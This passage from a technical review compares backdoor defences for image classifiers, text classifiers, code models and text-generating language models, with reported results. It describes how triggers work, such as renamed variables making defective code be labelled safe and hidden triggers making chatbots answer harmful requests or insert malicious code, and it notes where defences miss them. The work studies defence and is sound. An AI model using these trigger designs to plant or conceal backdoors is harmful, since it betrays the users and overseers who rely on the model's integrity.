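| ImageNet-1K | 20% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

Without any defence, clean models averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU therefore halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 and made the model unusable on ImageNet-1K, even when the model had no backdoor. NAD's accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what random guessing would give. Its ASR there was 50% for clean models too, so that figure can't show whether a backdoor remains. An unusable network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, and a mixture of such networks could average 50%.

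These results show that the default settings for I-BAU and NAD can work on one dataset and fail on another, but they don't prove that the methods can't work on large datasets. Abad and colleagues used the defaults in each method's official code, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences. A defender would notice such a collapse in accuracy and could try a smaller learning rate.

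A defence can also do better on the larger dataset. META-SIFT, which selects clean training data, kept about 71% accuracy on ImageNet-1K with an ASR no higher than 1.4%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was at most 13%.

When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A defender who runs such a method once can't tell from the clean accuracy whether ASR is low. The three detectors found BadNets backdoors in several networks but missed *Narcissus*, the clean-label attack.

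### Choosing settings without the ASR

Many reported settings come from experiments in which the researchers knew the attack and could see the ASR, as with BI-BAU, Path-Aware Minimization and LoRAcle. A real defender can measure clean accuracy, whether the optimisation converged, and how well a reconstructed trigger still works, but none of these measures whether the true trigger works. Clean accuracy can even be misleading, as it was for ANP and reconstructive neuron pruning, because a repair that does nothing preserves it perfectly.

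Wu and colleagues did not tune every defence for every test, partly because of the computation required and partly because nobody could use the results to choose settings in practice. They used the values recommended in each defence's paper or, if there were none, searched for values that reproduced the paper's accuracy and ASR and kept them for all other tests. This prevents tuning to each new attack, but choosing the starting values still required seeing the ASR.

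Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each defence on CIFAR-10. I-BAU's results barely changed, while the pruning settings of ANP, channel Lipschitzness pruning and entropy-based pruning strongly affected both ASR and accuracy. But I-BAU collapsed on ImageNet-1K, so low sensitivity on one dataset does not guarantee low sensitivity on another.

It would be fairer to choose settings using some attacks and report results only on others, such as tuning on BadNets and testing on SIG. This would also show how much performance a method loses when the defender can't see the ASR. Wu and Wang similarly suggest that the defender plant a known backdoor and tune against it.

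### Text classifiers

Trigger reconstruction is harder for text because words are discrete. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make one word slightly more like another. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) address this in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-Scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. Their method, DBS, represents each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. The weights come from a softmax:

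weight of token *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/τ)

The search adjusts the scores *z* by gradient descent so that the mixture makes the model classify clean sentences as a suspected target class. The temperature τ controls how evenly the mixture weights the tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0 at τ = 0.25.

A high temperature makes the search easier, but the search may then find a blend of words that no real sentence could contain. DBS therefore lowers the temperature in stages, which pushes the blend towards real tokens. If the loss gets stuck at a high value, DBS raises the temperature again. The defender can then insert the reconstructed words into clean sentences and fine-tune the model with the correct labels, as in Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, about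 half of them backdoored, covering seven architectures and three language tasks.

### Code models

A code model might have the task of labelling a piece of software as defective or safe. An attacker can train it to label any code as safe if a variable or function has a certain name, such as "testo_init". Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, developed EliBadCode to find and unlearn such triggers. The defender has the model and a few clean samples, and the method works as follows:

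1. Remove tokens that couldn't form part of a name in the programming language. CodeBERT, one of the models tested, has 50,265 tokens, so a two-token trigger has about 2.5 billion possibilities before this step.
2. In each code sample, find a name that the model pays little attention to, and put the candidate trigger there. Changing an important name could alter the prediction without any backdoor.
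3. Search for tokens that produce the target label. The search uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then tries them out.
4. Keep the tokens that cause the effect and discard the rest, since unlearning irrelevant tokens could harm ordinary performance.
5. Add the trigger to clean samples and fine-tune the model to break its link with the target label.

In the last step, Sun and colleagues give the triggered samples the attacker's label. Ordinary training on that label would strengthen the backdoor, so the loss on these samples has to rise, as in gradient ascent. To protect accuracy, they limit how many samples carry the trigger and which weights can change. With only two labels, pushing defective code away from "safe" pushes it towards "defective", so gradient ascent can't lead to another wrong answer.

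Sun and colleagues tested three attacks on three tasks and three models. For defect detection, EliBadCode reduced the average ASR of BadCode, an attack that renames variables and functions, from 99.76% to 2.64%, while accuracy fell by only 0.01%. It did better than DBS, which was designed for ordinary text. They report that it also removed a backdoor from StarCoder, a large language model for code. But all these attacks hide the trigger in names, and EliBadCode searches only names, so it would miss a trigger consisting of an unused line of code. Sun and colleagues argue that people and analysis tools can spot such triggers more easily.

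### Language models that generate text

A backdoor in a chatbot may make the model comply with harmful requests or write insecure code, rather than predict a target class. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the minimax approach to such backdoors. They observed that triggers shift a model's internal representations, or embeddings, in a fairly uniform direction. BEEAR therefore searches for one change to these embeddings that produces the unwanted behaviour across many prompts. It then trains the model to behave safely despite that change, and repeats the two steps.

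BEEAR resembles I-BAU but applies the perturbation inside the network. The perturbation doesn't have to correspond to real words, so BEEAR avoids the difficulty that DBS has to work around. In tests, the success rate of backdoors planted during training on human feedback fell from over 95% to under 1%. For a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, it fell from 47% to zero. The defender has to specify examples of safe and unwanted behaviour, so BEEAR may miss a backdoor whose purpose nobody anticipated.

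Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *CROW*. They found that a trigger makes a backdoored model's representations change unusually sharply from one layer to the next. CROW perturbs the embeddings of clean prompts to exaggerate these changes, then fine-tunes the model to keep its representations consistent across layers. It needs a small set of clean data but no description of the unwanted behaviour. In tests on Llama 2, CodeLlama and Mistral models of up to 13 billion parameters, it reduced the success of backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, caused refusals or inserted malicious code.

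Shared tests for language models are more recent. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* has more than 200 experiments covering eight attack strategies and six architectures, and includes seven defences. A presentation of the benchmark, *Backdoors on LLMs*, concludes that existing defences are not effective against backdoored jailbreaking, in which a trigger makes a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses. BEEAR's results are more encouraging for this kind of backdoor, but its defender already knew which behaviour to search for.
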